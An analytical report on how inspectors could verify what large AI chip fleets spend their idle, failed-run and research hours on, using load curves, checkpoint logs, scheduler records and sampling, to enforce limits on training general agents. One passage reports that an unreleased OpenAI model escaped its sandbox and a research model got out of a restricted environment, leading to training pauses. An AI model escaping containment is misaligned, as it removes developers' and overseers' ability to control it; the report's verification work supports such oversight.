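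One objection is that AI chips are too expensive to leave idle, so operators should eliminate the slack without any inspector. At $5 per chip-hour, the example fleet's peak reserve would rent for about $1 billion a quarter. Udinmwen (2026), in *SpaceX earns billions renting AI compute to Anthropic and Google*, reports that Musk warned engineers that "wasting GPUs" was a firing offence when renting out compute brought in more than half of SpaceX's revenue.

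The objection is largely right about unused capacity but less helpful about slack as a whole, because an inspector cares about the work that runs when demand is low.

| Use of the quiet hours | Place in the inspector's balance | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| None | Unused capacity | Low power draw and no assigned job |
| Batch and off-peak requests | Declared work, once verified | Customers' token counts and bills |
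| The operator's own experiments | Loosely described use | Code, data and results |
| Lease to another company | Depends on the tenant's work | Lease dates and the tenant's records |

Research is the easiest of these uses to fit into a single night. Leases usually run for months, so an operator that needs its chips back at nine in the morning has little to offer a tenant. The supply of batch jobs depends on how much work customers will postpone. But most developers have a queue of experiments, and can stop one at a checkpoint when the morning traffic arrives.

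If the example fleet followed DeepSeek's practice, all 199 million of its idle chip-hours could become research hours. That would avoid waste, but research hours are harder to verify than idle ones, so an inspector may find it easier to deal with an operator that switches its servers off at night. Pressure to keep chips busy can also produce work of no value, like the tests that xAI teams reportedly reran.

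### Reading the load curve

Traffic gives an inspector a way to estimate how many chips a service should have needed. Language models do two kinds of work, reading the user's input and writing the output, and they do them at different speeds:

**nodes needed = input tokens per second ÷ input speed of a node + output tokens per second ÷ output speed of a node**

DeepSeek's figures are detailed enough to estimate how many nodes its service needed from the number of tokens it processed. The service read 608 billion tokens in the day and wrote 168 billion. A node read about 73,700 tokens per second or wrote about 14,800. Reading therefore needed 95.5 nodes on average and writing needed 131.4. The total of 226.9 is so close to the 226.75 DeepSeek reported that DeepSeek presumably calculated the speeds from the same totals, so the match doesn't independently confirm the node count. To check the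 count, an inspector would have to measure the speeds separately, on the same model and the same kind of server.

Small errors in those speeds matter. On DeepSeek's ratio, the example fleet's service would use 881 million chip-hours in 90 days. If the inspector's speed estimates were 5% too low, the traffic would seem to justify about 46 million extra chip-hours, or about 21,500 chips running for the whole period. The speeds also change with the traffic. In DeepSeek's service, 56.3% of input tokens matched text that it had already processed and stored, which saved most of the work of processing them again. With fewer repeats, the same number of tokens would need more chips.

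Counting requests would be much less accurate than counting tokens. *AGFT* (2025) examined a week of traffic from May 2024 on Microsoft's Azure cloud and found that the average input ranged from about 1,200 to 2,100 tokens from hour to hour. The inspector couldn't use bills to confirm all the tokens either, because DeepSeek's website and app are free. The inspector would need the service's own traffic logs, with customers' requests separated from those of the company's researchers.

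The quiet hours are fairly predictable. *WarmServe* (2025) found that peaks followed a regular cycle in every trace it studied. A simple forecast based on previous days and the most recent traffic predicted average load with 94.7% accuracy and peak load with 92.7%. These forecasting errors should partly cancel over 90 days, unlike an error in the speed of a node. An operator could therefore declare roughly how many chips it expects to release each night and what it plans to run on them, and the inspector could compare the plan with what happened.

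Power readings offer a second comparison. *From Servers to Sites* (2026) recorded the power draw of an H100 serving a small model at one request every four seconds, and it rose and fell as requests arrived and finished. The paper also generated artificial power curves from traffic, with a median error in total energy below 5% for most of the ordinary models it tested. An inspector could use this approach to estimate how much power a site should draw on a quiet night.

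Power tracks traffic less closely on some servers. *Smoothing the Ramp, Not the Peak* (2026) cites evidence that chips can draw a lot of power while doing little visible work. If an operator spreads the night's few requests over all its servers without releasing any, power may fall much less than traffic does. A better baseline would be the site's own readings from nights when the inspector has confirmed that it only served users.

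If power use stays high when traffic falls, the operator still needs to explain why, and will often have a good reason. DeepSeek's power draw may barely have dropped at night, since the nodes it withdrew from the service went straight to research and training. By comparing power use with traffic, an inspector could work out which hours to ask about and roughly how many chips were involved, in DeepSeek's case an average of 410. The inspector should then be able to look up the jobs that ran on those chips in the scheduler's log.

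## Failed, aborted and restarted training runs

Developers use "failed run" for at least four different events. A run can crash because a chip or a program breaks. It can become unstable, so engineers return to an earlier checkpoint and try again, which they call a rollback. Someone can stop it because the results are disappointing. It can also finish but produce a model that the company decides not to release. The chips were running in all four cases, so the hours count as loosely described use.

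| Event | Work lost | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| Crash | Everything since the last checkpoint | The last checkpoint and an error log |
| Rollback | Everything since an earlier checkpoint, given up on purpose | The earlier checkpoint, a log of the abandoned stretch and perhaps checkpoints from it |
| Run stopped early | None | Every checkpoint saved before the stop |
| Finished model, not released | None | A complete model |

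A crash normally destroys no more than one checkpoint interval's worth of training. An operator's claim that crashes account for weeks of missing work is therefore plausible only if there were a great many crashes or checkpoints were very infrequent.

### Time lost to crashes

Kokolis and colleagues give a formula for the share of a run's time that goes into lasting progress. For a long run with high priority, which seldom waits for chips, it is approximately

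**productive share = (1 − failures per day × (restart time + half the checkpoint interval)) ÷ (1 + write time ÷ checkpoint interval)**

with restart time and the interval in days in the top line. The formula uses half the interval because a crash comes, on average, midway between two checkpoints. The bottom line accounts for the time the run spends saving checkpoints.

A run on 8,192 chips (1,024 servers) with the failure rate of Meta's larger cluster, 6.5 failures per thousand node-days, would crash 6.66 times a day, or once every 3.6 hours. If checkpoints were hourly and took no time to save, and each restart took ten minutes, each crash would waste an average of 40 minutes (ten to restart and 30 to repeat lost work). The total would be 266 minutes a day.

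| Checkpoint interval | Time restarting | Time repeating lost work | Total lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 minutes | 4.6% | 13.9% | 18.5% |
| 20 minutes | 4.6% | 4.6% | 9.2% |

The formula is valid only if the time lost to a crash is much shorter than the usual time between crashes. Losing 40 minutes per crash, with 3.6 hours between crashes, is near the limit, but Kokolis and colleagues found the formula accurate to within about 5% in simulations of jobs of roughly this size.

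Slow saves can reverse the result. If every save halted the run for five minutes, a figure Meta's engineers considered realistic, hourly checkpoints would lose 25% of the time and 20-minute checkpoints 27%. Saving can be much faster. Lablup estimated 18 to 32 seconds per save on its cluster, although its training job used only 480 chips. With 30-second saves, 20-minute checkpoints are better again, losing 11% of the time compared with 19% for hourly ones.

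Lablup's records also support the assumption that a crash loses about half a checkpoint interval of work. For most of the training, the job saved a checkpoint about every 2.2 hours, and 23 abnormal terminations lost an average of 0.98 hours each. The job lost 22.6 of 1,294 hours, or 1.7%. The share was small because a job on 60 servers seldom crashes. Restarting was slower than in the worked example, with a median of 31 minutes just to load the checkpoint and data. At that speed, the 8,192-chip run with hourly checkpoints would lose 28% of its time.

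For every 100,000 chips that the example fleet devotes to runs like the one in the table, hourly checkpoints would mean about 30 million chip-hours of repeated work in 90 days and another 10 million of restarting. The repeated work looks like ordinary training on a power meter. It should be easy to explain, though, because the training log will contain the same step numbers twice, with the same data. (A step is one update of the model.)

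Operators may not have these totals ready. Kokolis and colleagues had no reliable way to track restart time or repeated work across Meta's clusters, so they assumed typical values. An inspector who asks for the totals may have to calculate them from the logs of individual runs.

### How jobs end

On Meta's larger cluster, 60% of jobs completed and 24% failed, meaning the program ended with an error. The scheduler pre-empted another 10%, stopping them to make room for more urgent work. Hardware failures affected 0.2% of jobs, but those jobs accounted for 18.7% of runtime.

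The 18.7% is the whole runtime of the affected jobs, most of it productive, and not the time lost. If a job trains for six days and crashes half an hour after a checkpoint, all six days count toward the 18.7%, but only half an hour of work is lost. The similarity to the 18.5% in the worked example is a coincidence, and an inspector shouldn't let an operator count a fifth of its chip-hours as lost based on either number.

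One fault can also interrupt many unrelated jobs. A job on 1,024 of Meta's chips crashed and went back into the queue 35 times. Because the job had high priority, the scheduler stopped other jobs 548 times to make room for it. Someone reading the records of those smaller jobs would see hundreds of interruptions that weren't caused by faults in the jobs themselves.

Older records show roughly how much failed jobs' share of GPU time varies. *Characterization and Prediction of Deep Learning Workloads in Large-Scale GPU Datacenters* (Hu, Sun and colleagues, 2021) covers six months of jobs from 2020 at SenseTime, a Chinese AI company. Of the GPU jobs, 37.6% ended without completing, and failed jobs took 9.3% of GPU time. Estimates of the failed jobs' share in a 2017 Microsoft trace, which the paper uses for comparison, range from 18% to just over a third. Microsoft's scheduler retried failed jobs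 automatically, and the trace combined the attempts. It lists one job as lasting 60 days over three attempts, but the successful attempt took only about 25 days.

At SenseTime, fewer than a quarter of jobs on 64 or more GPUs completed, and users cancelled about 70%. Both traces predate today's large language models, but a recent one shows the same pattern more strongly. *SAKURAONE* (Konishi, Tsubouchi and Tsuruta, 2026) describes an 800-chip H100 cluster in Japan on which a single project trained medical language models in early 2025. Failed jobs made up 16.9% of all jobs but only 0.3% of GPU time, because most failed almost immediately. Cancelled jobs took 73.5% of GPU time.

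Most of that 73.5% was probably not waste. It is hard to predict how many steps a model needs, so the staff set a high maximum, watched the results and stopped each job when the model had stopped improving or the run looked unpromising. The scheduler recorded both outcomes as "cancelled". It also recorded some hardware faults this way, when someone noticed the fault and stopped the job by hand.

An inspector can't infer from one project on 800 chips what share of chip-hours would go to cancelled or failed jobs at a frontier developer. But if the project's proportions held for 100,000 chips of the example fleet, cancelled jobs would account for 159 million chip-hours in a quarter and failed jobs for less than one million. Cancellations deserve far more of an inspector's attention than crashes, even though most reliability research is about crashes.

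### Runs that stopped, restarted or went back

While training Llama 3 405B, Meta had an unexpected interruption about every three hours. To keep the total time lost under 10% at that rate, Meta would have had to lose less than 19 minutes per interruption on average, including the restart and repeated work.

One training job on Lablup's cluster ran well for 25 hours, then failed 30 times in a row as the software kept restarting it under the same conditions. Failed sequences of automatic retries took up about 2.7% of total training time. Manual recoveries were slower than automatic ones, taking a median of 3.3 hours and up to 53 hours when a fault came at night or on a weekend.

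The fullest public account of rollbacks is in *K2-Horizon* (2026), a report by the K2 Team at Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence on six openly published models. The largest has 375 billion parameters, and its main training took 450,000 steps. Its loss, which measures how badly the model predicts the next piece of text, sometimes jumped. The team usually responded by resuming from the latest checkpoint, at most 250 steps back. In 40 cases it went back further, once by 4,217 steps.

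Around step 199,500, the loss jumped from about 0.9 to about 18. The team resumed the run from just before the jump, but the loss spiked again at step 199,538 in five of the six attempts that reached it. Training got past that step only after the team rolled back to step 196,000. The problem returned about a thousand steps later, and the run restarted from the same checkpoint more than forty times before another rollback helped.

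In the first of the run's two phases, 69% of the spikes occurred in stretches of training that the team later discarded, and in the second phase 35% did. These percentages don't measure the share of computing time discarded. If every rollback had gone back as many steps as the longest one in its phase, the rollbacks would have discarded about 164,000 steps, more than a third of the length of the finished run. The true total must be far lower, and anyone with the logs could calculate it.

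*K2-V2* (2025), on an earlier model from the same group, describes a severe spike at around step 464,000, after which the software restarted the job and alerted staff on Slack. The team analysed both the clean run and the abandoned branches, so it had kept records of both.

A run can also stop for reasons unrelated to its results. OpenAI paused frontier training in August 2026 after an unreleased model escaped its sandbox, according to Heath (2026), in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*. A second pause followed an incident on 20 September, when an internal research model got out of a restricted training environment, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026). A paused run can resume from its checkpoints, and its chips are free for other work in the meantime, so an inspector would want the dates of the pause and the scheduler's record of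 what ran on the chips during it.

### What an abandoned run can leave

An inspector who is told that a training run failed still needs to know what the run trained, on how many chips and for how long. A developer may sincerely call a run a failure because the model came out a little worse than its predecessor, or too late to sell, but the model may still be capable. Both of OpenAI's pauses followed incidents with models that no customer could use.

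A training run that stops early can still leave a good model. *K2-Horizon* gives test scores for its largest model after each of four late stages of training. The model scored 89.1 on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, after the first of these stages and 89.5 after the last. Its score on AIME 2026, a mathematics competition, rose more, from 81.3 to 92.5. If the team had stopped after the first of these stages, it would have had a model with almost all of the final version's general knowledge.

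A new run can also start from a checkpoint of an abandoned one. *Reversible Foundations* (2026) describes a 120-billion-parameter model whose first training run lasted 3,009 steps. The last checkpoint was corrupted, so the second run began from the one at step 2,909. The developers documented this restart, which explains why the two logs overlap by 100 steps. If an inspector had dismissed the first run as a failure, the second would have seemed to use too little computation for its results. Every declared run should therefore come with the checkpoint it started from, and an inspector should be able to trace the chain of checkpoints back to a model with random weights.

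A chain of training runs can branch and rejoin. The K2 Team used reinforcement learning to train five separate versions of its largest model, each for a different field such as search or tool use, and then merged their weights into one. A developer might reasonably classify the five versions as intermediate work because none was the final product, but each had gone through agent training. The merge took a few minutes, so anyone who looked only at the length of the last job would miss nearly all the computation behind the result.

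### What the records can settle

A developer can answer most of these questions if it keeps checkpoints, loss curves and restart logs. The checkpoints are the most valuable, because an inspector can load one and test whether the model behaves like a narrow tool or a general agent. Inspectors have good reason to test more than one, because a single checkpoint can lead them to badly underestimate the model. During the training of K2-Horizon's 3.7-billion-parameter model, the score on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, fell by about 28 points at one checkpoint and recovered by the next one tested. The loss showed no sign of the drop.

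Developers usually delete checkpoints to save storage, which is a fair reason if the rule is to keep all of them. The K2 Team saved one about every 250 steps, or some 1,800 over the largest model's main training. The weights alone take 758 gigabytes per checkpoint, so the full set would fill about 1.4 petabytes. The team deleted most of them over time and usually kept one for every 5,000 steps, or about 90. Also keeping the last checkpoint before each of the 40 rollbacks would bring the total to roughly 100 terabytes, less than a twentieth of the storage attached to Lablup's 504-chip cluster. That is a minor expense for a frontier developer, so an inspector could reasonably require developers to keep these checkpoints, along with the final checkpoint of every run that someone stops.

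Loss curves are much smaller and can show whether a run matches its log. *Plumbline* (2026), a study of faults in training software, found that repeated uninterrupted runs differed in loss by at most 0.02%. If rerunning the same code and data gives a curve that differs by much more than this, the mismatch needs an explanation, though the cause may be innocent. In one case, the software failed to restore part of its state after a restart, raised no error, and produced a loss up to 3.7% away from that of an uninterrupted run. An inspector who finds a mismatch just after a restart should look for a bug before suspecting a false record.

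Restart logs are useful only if they include the program's own output. In *GPUAlert*, Agarwal and Ekbal (2026) tried to identify the cause of failure in 474 training logs. They were right 13% of the time using the exit code, the number a program returns when it ends, and 99.8% of the time using the log's text. They had produced most of the failures deliberately on one machine, which makes the task easier, but the text-based method also identified the cause of 23 of 24 failures from public bug reports. The method can show why a program stopped, but not what it was training.

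The inspector can check the developer's list of checkpoints against storage traffic. Lablup identified 523 checkpoints from bursts of traffic to its storage system, without using the training software's records. During most of the training they came at nearly regular intervals, and each was about 1.3 terabytes. A run that supposedly crashed before saving anything should have left no such bursts. If there were several, the developer should be able to produce the checkpoints or a record of their deletion. Until it does, the run's chip-hours should count toward the unexplained remainder.

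## Research clusters and experimental compute

Much of the computing behind a new AI model happens before the training run that produces it. Researchers test ideas on small models, generate data, fix bugs and train models that never leave the company. If a developer logs this work only as "research", it is likely to be the largest vaguely described use of its chips.

### The small share of final runs

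In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, Denain and Wu (2026) estimated for Epoch AI how three developers divided their spending on research and development (R&D) compute. They compared each company's total with the cost of its final training runs, the runs that directly produced released models.

| Company | Period | R&D compute spending | Share for final runs |
|---|---|---|---|
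| OpenAI | 2024 | about $5 billion | 9.6% |
| MiniMax | October 2024 to September 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% |
| Z.ai | July 2024 to June 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% |

The Chinese developers MiniMax and Z.ai disclosed their spending when they went public in Hong Kong in January 2026. For OpenAI, Epoch AI relied on press reports of documents shown to investors, which put training at $3 billion. The documents also listed $1 billion of research compute, with the cost spread over "multiple years". Epoch AI assumed two years, which implies that OpenAI spent $2 billion on research compute in 2024. If the cost were spread over four years, the total for training and research compute would be $7 billion, and the final runs' share would be just under 7%.

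The costs of the final runs are estimates too, mostly based on the FLOP in each run:

**cost = FLOP ÷ (peak FLOP per second × MFU × 3,600) × price per chip-hour**

The formula gives chip-hours before the price is applied, so an inspector could use it too. Denain and Wu assumed an MFU of 15% to 35% for most training and a price of $1.50 to $3.00 per chip-hour, then ran 50,000 simulations with values drawn randomly around those ranges. Some of the FLOP counts were also guesses. MiniMax's video model Hailuo 02 could have cost from $5 million to $51 million, and excluding the Hailuo family lowers the company's share to 12.2%, with a 90% interval from 6.4% to 23.5%. For OpenAI's GPT-4.5, Epoch AI had better evidence about the cluster than about the FLOP count, and assumed 40,000 to 100,000 H100s running for 90 to 165 days, which gives 86 million to 396 million chip-hours for a single run.

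The main finding holds despite these large errors, because OpenAI's final runs would have to have cost five times the estimate to reach half of its R&D spending.

The study gives two MFU ranges for reinforcement learning, 5% to 20% in the text and 1% to 10% in the appendix. The effect on the three shares depends on how much reinforcement learning the models had. The discrepancy matters more to an inspector, because agent training is mostly reinforcement learning. On the chips that Denain and Wu assumed, a run of 10²⁴ FLOP would take 1.4 million chip-hours at 20% MFU and 28 million at 1%.

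Denain and Wu also warn against treating a share of spending as a share of FLOP. Experiments use chips less efficiently than final runs because researchers wait between runs, debug and restart failed jobs. If OpenAI's research had run at half the MFU of its final runs, the final runs would have accounted for 17.5% of the FLOP but 9.6% of the spending. An inspector who counts chip-hours can use the spending shares more directly, since cloud bills depend on chip-hours rather than FLOP.

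If the half of the example fleet that doesn't serve users does R&D, it provides 1.08 billion chip-hours in 90 days. At OpenAI's ratio, final runs would use 104 million of those and everything else would use 976 million, nearly five times the peak reserve. At MiniMax's ratio, everything else would still use 836 million. Chips that move from serving to research at night would add to this.

The 976 million chip-hours include failed runs, which an inspector shouldn't count twice, and some idle time between experiments, which belongs under unused capacity. According to Denain and Wu, the rest went mainly to trials at various scales, generating synthetic data (training data that a model writes), testing ideas before a final run, and models that the company never releases. Their figures don't break down the hours by use. A developer could explain much of the total by declaring its largest trials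 and unreleased models the same way it declares its final runs.

### How a research cluster shares out its chips

Inspectors could not read through every experiment on a large research cluster. The larger of the two Meta research clusters that Kokolis and colleagues studied received an average of 7,200 jobs a day.

Meta gives each project an allocation, which caps the number of GPUs its users can hold. Within those limits, the scheduler ranks waiting jobs by the project's allocation, the job's age and other factors. A higher-priority job can displace one that has run for at least two hours, and no job can run for more than seven days. An inspector can therefore use the scheduler's records to find out which project used which chips and when, but not what the project was trying to build.

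The seven-day limit also means that a job in the log is often only part of a training run. A run as long as Llama 3 405B's 54 days would need at least eight successive jobs, even if nothing failed. The inspector has to link these jobs before judging the size of the run, most reliably by using the checkpoints that each job loads and saves.

Kokolis and colleagues found that a small share of jobs used most of the GPU time on the two clusters they studied. Over 90% of jobs used less than one eight-chip server, and together took under 10% of GPU time. More than 40% of jobs used a single GPU, for development or model testing. Jobs on 256 or more GPUs took over 66% of GPU time on the larger cluster and 52% on the smaller one, which specialized in computer vision. Jobs on about 4,000 GPUs were less than 1% of all jobs but used 12% of the GPU resources.

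An inspector can therefore cover most of the chip time by examining few of the jobs. At 83% utilization, the larger cluster's 16,000 chips would supply about 29 million chip-hours in 90 days, of which 19 million would go to jobs on 256 chips or more. If those jobs lasted a day on average, there would be at most about 3,100 of them, or one in every 200 jobs. The 4,000-chip jobs would number about 35. It makes sense to start with the jobs that used the most chip-hours and work down the list.

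Small jobs can't be ignored. If they took 10% of the example fleet's research time, they would use 108 million chip-hours, the equivalent of 50,000 chips running for the full period. Some may also be parts of the same training run, because reinforcement learning can spread its attempts at a task over many separate machines. Grouping small jobs by project and by the checkpoint they load would show whether hundreds of them served one larger effort.

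Sampling can help with whatever remains. Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose that AI companies regularly publish how they divide their compute. Each report would describe perhaps 30 of the projects that the company says do not advance its models' capabilities, chosen at random in proportion to the compute they used. If an inspector drew from all research projects in this way, the chance of picking a particular project at least once would be

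**1 − (1 − the project's share of research compute)³⁰**

A project with 10% of the research compute would turn up in the sample 96% of the time, one with 5% would turn up 79% of the time, and one with 1% only 26%. In the example fleet, 1% of research time is 10.8 million chip-hours, or 5,000 chips for three months, which is enough for a large project. The inspector would need about 300 draws to have a 95% chance of finding a project that size. Checking that many is a lot of work, but far less than checking all 650,000 jobs, and it depends on jobs being logged under the correct projects.

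### OpenAI's 20% pledge

People outside a company have very little chance of checking how it divides its research compute. In July 2023, OpenAI set up a team called Superalignment to work out how to control AI systems smarter than people. It promised the effort "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years". It disbanded the team less than a year later.

Kahn (2024), in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, cited half a dozen people familiar with OpenAI's Superalignment team who said it never received anything close to 20%. OpenAI set compute budgets every quarter, and researchers could request extra capacity, known as "flex", between budget meetings. The sources said executives routinely refused the team's requests. Jan Leike, who led the team with Ilya Sutskever, wrote when he resigned that they had sometimes been "struggling for compute". Saunders (2024), a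 former OpenAI employee, told a Senate committee that the leaders and many key researchers left after struggling to get the resources they needed. According to Tech Brew, the New Yorker in 2026 put the team's actual share at around 1% to 2%, on the oldest hardware.

OpenAI did not respond to Kahn. Members of the US Senate then asked the company what percentage of its computing went to safety research. After OpenAI answered the lawmakers in a letter, its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote in a post quoted by NDTV that the company was committed to allocating at least 20% "to safety efforts across the entire company". This commitment does not show how much computing any team had used.

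Kahn's sources were anonymous, but Leike and Saunders spoke on the record, and their accounts agree with the others. The team probably got much less compute than its members expected. It is harder to establish whether OpenAI broke its promise, because nobody had defined the 20%. One of Kahn's sources said the team never learned whether it meant 20% each year, 5% a year for four years, or perhaps 1% or 2% at first and most of the compute in the fourth year. Under the last interpretation, the New Yorker's figure would have been on schedule when OpenAI disbanded the team. Altman's version also spread the 20% over all the company's safety work, whereas the original announcement had linked it to the new team's effort.

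OpenAI's scheduler logs could presumably show how many chip-hours the team used, but not which chips belonged in the total or which projects counted as safety work. An inspector who relies on a declared allocation needs a fixed list of chips, a period and a rule for assigning projects, all agreed before the period begins.

Financial accounts have since become more detailed, but they rarely help with this problem. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) cites projections that OpenAI's R&D compute spending would rise to about $9 billion in 2025. A Chinese news report, 财联社's *上市前夕“负重”狂奔！OpenAI去年支出高达340亿美元* (2026), cites audited figures that put all of OpenAI's R&D spending that year at about $19 billion, but that total includes more than chips. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026) reports that amount for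 the first half of 2026. Sacra puts the third-quarter expense at $9.863 billion and notes that it covers more than serving customers. MiniMax and Z.ai disclosed much smaller amounts, but their disclosures were more useful because they stated R&D compute separately.

Even a separate total for research would not show shifts between kinds of research. The Irish Times' *OpenAI’s ChatGPT push triggers senior staff exits* (2026) cites ten current and former employees who said OpenAI had moved resources from experimental work to the language models behind ChatGPT. Such a shift can leave the research total unchanged.

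OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) provides a more precise example. On 7 August 2026, the company restricted work on its Astra model after early evidence that it might have critical cyber capabilities. In the following week, the number of GPUs assigned to reinforcement learning on Astra-class models fell by 59.2%, while the number assigned to other classes rose by 17.2%, which offset about 85% of the fall. These percentages imply that the Astra class's share of these GPUs dropped from about a quarter to about a tenth, while the total fell by only about 2%. Someone who could see only the total would have missed nearly all of the change. OpenAI could see it because it tracks allocation by model class, so an inspector could reasonably ask for the same breakdown.

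### What is being trained, and for what

Checking whether any chips are training a model is useful at a data centre that is only supposed to answer customers' requests. In a research cluster, some chips are nearly always training a model, and a rule that permits narrow tools allows a great deal of training. Even a sensor that detected training without error could not distinguish a trial of a weather model from a trial of a general agent.

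Training is also getting harder to define. Epoch AI, in an article with policy writers from Google DeepMind, wrote that when the EU drafted its AI Act, pre-training, the long first stage in which a model learns from a mass of data, accounted for 90% to 99% of training compute. Developers now also use a lot of compute for generating data, for distillation (training one model on another's output) and for reward models, which score a model's answers during reinforcement learning. If a large model generates the data for a small one, it is unclear whether the small model's training compute should include the compute used to train the large one.

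For each of these activities, the inspector needs to know where the output went.

| Activity | Does it train a model? | What the inspector has to find out |
|---|---|---|
| Small-scale trial | Yes | Which tasks and data it used, and which larger run it prepared |
| Generating synthetic data | No | Which models later trained on the data |
| Training a reward model | Yes, a model that scores answers | Which model learned from the scores |
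| Generating attempts for reinforcement learning | No, another step updates the model | Which model learned from the attempts |
| Testing a checkpoint | No | Which checkpoint, and whether the results went back into training |

Dean and Larsen put tests, attempts for reinforcement learning and the company's own use of coding agents into one category, internal inference, because in each a finished or half-finished model is producing output. Their proposed log would record whether that output feeds into training. For an R&D job, it would also record the owner and link to the code, the datasets, any jobs or AI agents that the job started, and any agent that started it. Those links are becoming more important because an inspector who asks a researcher about an experiment may find that an agent launched it. By mid-August 2026, OpenAI's research organization was getting 3.1 workdays of effort from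 AI agents for every workday of human labour, and the number of experiments per active experimenter was the highest since tracking began in January 2025.

The purpose of research is harder to verify than its content. Dean and Larsen want to separate work that improves a model's capabilities from work that doesn't, but concede that they have no crisp definition. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* expects regulators to have great difficulty telling safety research from capabilities research, because companies know more than regulators do and most projects will mix the two. It suggests requiring companies to publish the code and results of research they declare as safety work, so that any advance in capabilities would also benefit their competitors. Auditors with extensive internal access would check the records and decide what a company may withhold. Publication could account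 for some research hours with little effort, but the proposal acknowledges that researchers may avoid using the company's best code in experiments if they would then have to publish it.

A rule about tools and agents avoids part of this difficulty because it applies to the model, not the researcher's motives. Between 20 July and 6 August 2026, most of OpenAI's reinforcement learning on Astra-class models was meant to test new safety and security measures. That may be an excellent reason to run the experiments, but they were still reinforcement learning on one of the company's most capable models. Under a rule against general agents, an inspector would need the starting checkpoint, the tasks, the reward method, and the last checkpoint from each run. The inspector can compare the stated purpose with the code and test results, but that purpose can't show that the resulting model was a narrow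 tool.

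## How much agent training the slack could absorb

In the example fleet, nearly half of all chip-hours could be slack, most of it in research. To judge how serious that is, an inspector has to convert the hours into FLOP, compare the result with training runs of known size, and discount the hours that would be of little use for training.

### From chip-hours to FLOP

The conversion is

**FLOP = chip-hours × 3,600 × peak FLOP per second × MFU**

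An H100 can do at most about 9.89 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second on 16-bit numbers, a common format in training. One percent of the example fleet, or 21.6 million chip-hours, would deliver 7.7 × 10²⁵ FLOP if every chip ran at its peak. At 30% MFU, a reasonable figure for pre-training, it would deliver 2.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Reinforcement learning has a lower MFU. At 10%, which is closer to its usual range, the total would be 7.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP, and at 1%, the lowest figure Denain and Wu give for it, 7.7 × 10²³.

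The 10% figure can be checked against a real job. *INTELLECT-3* (Senghaas, Obeid and colleagues, 2025) reports that the company Prime Intellect, when training a 106-billion-parameter model with reinforcement learning, used 44 nodes to generate attempts at tasks and 16 to update the model. Updating a model on a token takes about three times as much arithmetic as generating the token. If the 16 updating nodes ran at 30% MFU, the 44 generating nodes ran below 4%, because they did a third as much arithmetic on nearly three times as many chips. The whole job would then average about 11% MFU.

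Number formats add some uncertainty because chips do more operations per second on shorter numbers. Denain and Wu used a peak of 1.513 × 10¹⁵ operations per second for a model trained with 8-bit numbers. With that peak, one percent of the fleet would deliver 1.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP at 10% MFU, about 50% more.

### How large real fleets are

Epoch AI estimated how much compute five developers were using in December 2025:

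| Developer | H100-equivalents | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 1.25–2.19 million |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 1.01–2.55 million |
| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 0.84–1.72 million |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 0.61–1.64 million |
| SpaceXAI | 615,000 | 0.55–0.70 million |

The example fleet is almost exactly the size of the Meta estimate, but it will probably be small for a leading developer by the end of 2026. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) cites outside forecasts that OpenAI and Anthropic would each have five to six gigawatts of capacity by then, which suggests about four times as much computing power as a year earlier. OpenAI would have roughly 7 million H100-equivalents and Anthropic nearly 5 million. One percent of OpenAI's total over 90 days would be 151 million chip-hours.

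The OpenAI estimate comes from the company's disclosed power capacity and an assumed mix of chips. It leaves out the servers Microsoft uses to run OpenAI's models for its own customers, which might add about 25%. An inspector who counts chips would not need these estimates, but they show that a one percent error is already larger at the biggest companies than in the example fleet.

### Training an agent from an existing model

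Small agents take very little computing to train. *Context-Aware RL for Agentic and Multimodal LLMs* (2026) reports about 288 chip-hours for a reinforcement learning run on an agent with 8 billion parameters. *Correctness vs Efficiency* (2026) reports using 256 H100s for about 16 hours, or 4,100 chip-hours, for a coding agent with 32 billion parameters. A whole study can also use a modest amount of computing. *How Data Scales in Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) used about 61,000 H100-hours, including 32,000 for a set of 324 runs.

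Runs meant to improve a model as much as possible take much longer. After releasing the model described in *Olmo 3* (2025), its developers continued their best reinforcement learning run for another 21 days on 224 GPUs, or 113,000 chip-hours. In *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025) ran one experiment on an 8-billion-parameter model for 100,000 GPU-hours on Nvidia GB200s. Each GB200 counts as about 2.5 H100-equivalents, so that is about 250,000 chip-hours on the example fleet's scale. Both runs trained models to reason rather than to act as agents, but they used the same kind of training.

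The largest recent example is Composer 2.5, a coding agent from Cursor, a programming-tools company now called Grok Build. Cursor started from Kimi K2.5, an open model by the Chinese company Moonshot AI. According to Cursor's *Composer*, 85% of the compute in Composer 2.5 went into the training that Cursor added. That is about 5.7 times (85 ÷ 15) the compute used to train Kimi K2.5.

Cursor gives no total in FLOP, but similar models allow a rough estimate. The usual approximation for pre-training is

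**FLOP ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens**

Kimi K2.5 has about a trillion parameters, but only the 32 billion it uses for any one token count in the formula. For recent models of the same general design, *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026) reports about 8.2 trillion tokens of pre-training, and *DeepSeek-V4* (DeepSeek-AI, 2026) reports 33 trillion for its larger model. If Kimi K2.5 was pre-trained on a number of tokens between these two, the base took 1.6 × 10²⁴ to 6.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP and Cursor's added training took 9 × 10²⁴ to 3.6 × 10²⁵. At 10% MFU, the added training comes to 25 million to 101 million chip-hours, or 1.2% to 4.7% of the example fleet's total for the quarter.

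The true number of chip-hours may be lower. *Composer 2 Technical Report* (Cursor Research Team, 2026) describes ordinary pre-training of the previous version on code before the reinforcement learning, and pre-training has a higher MFU. Cursor also trained that version with 8-bit and 4-bit numbers. But even a third of the low estimate would be more than 30 times the run by Khatri and colleagues.

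| Training run | Starting point | Chip-hours | Runs that fit in 1% of the example fleet |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32B coding agent | Existing model | 4,100 | 5,300 |
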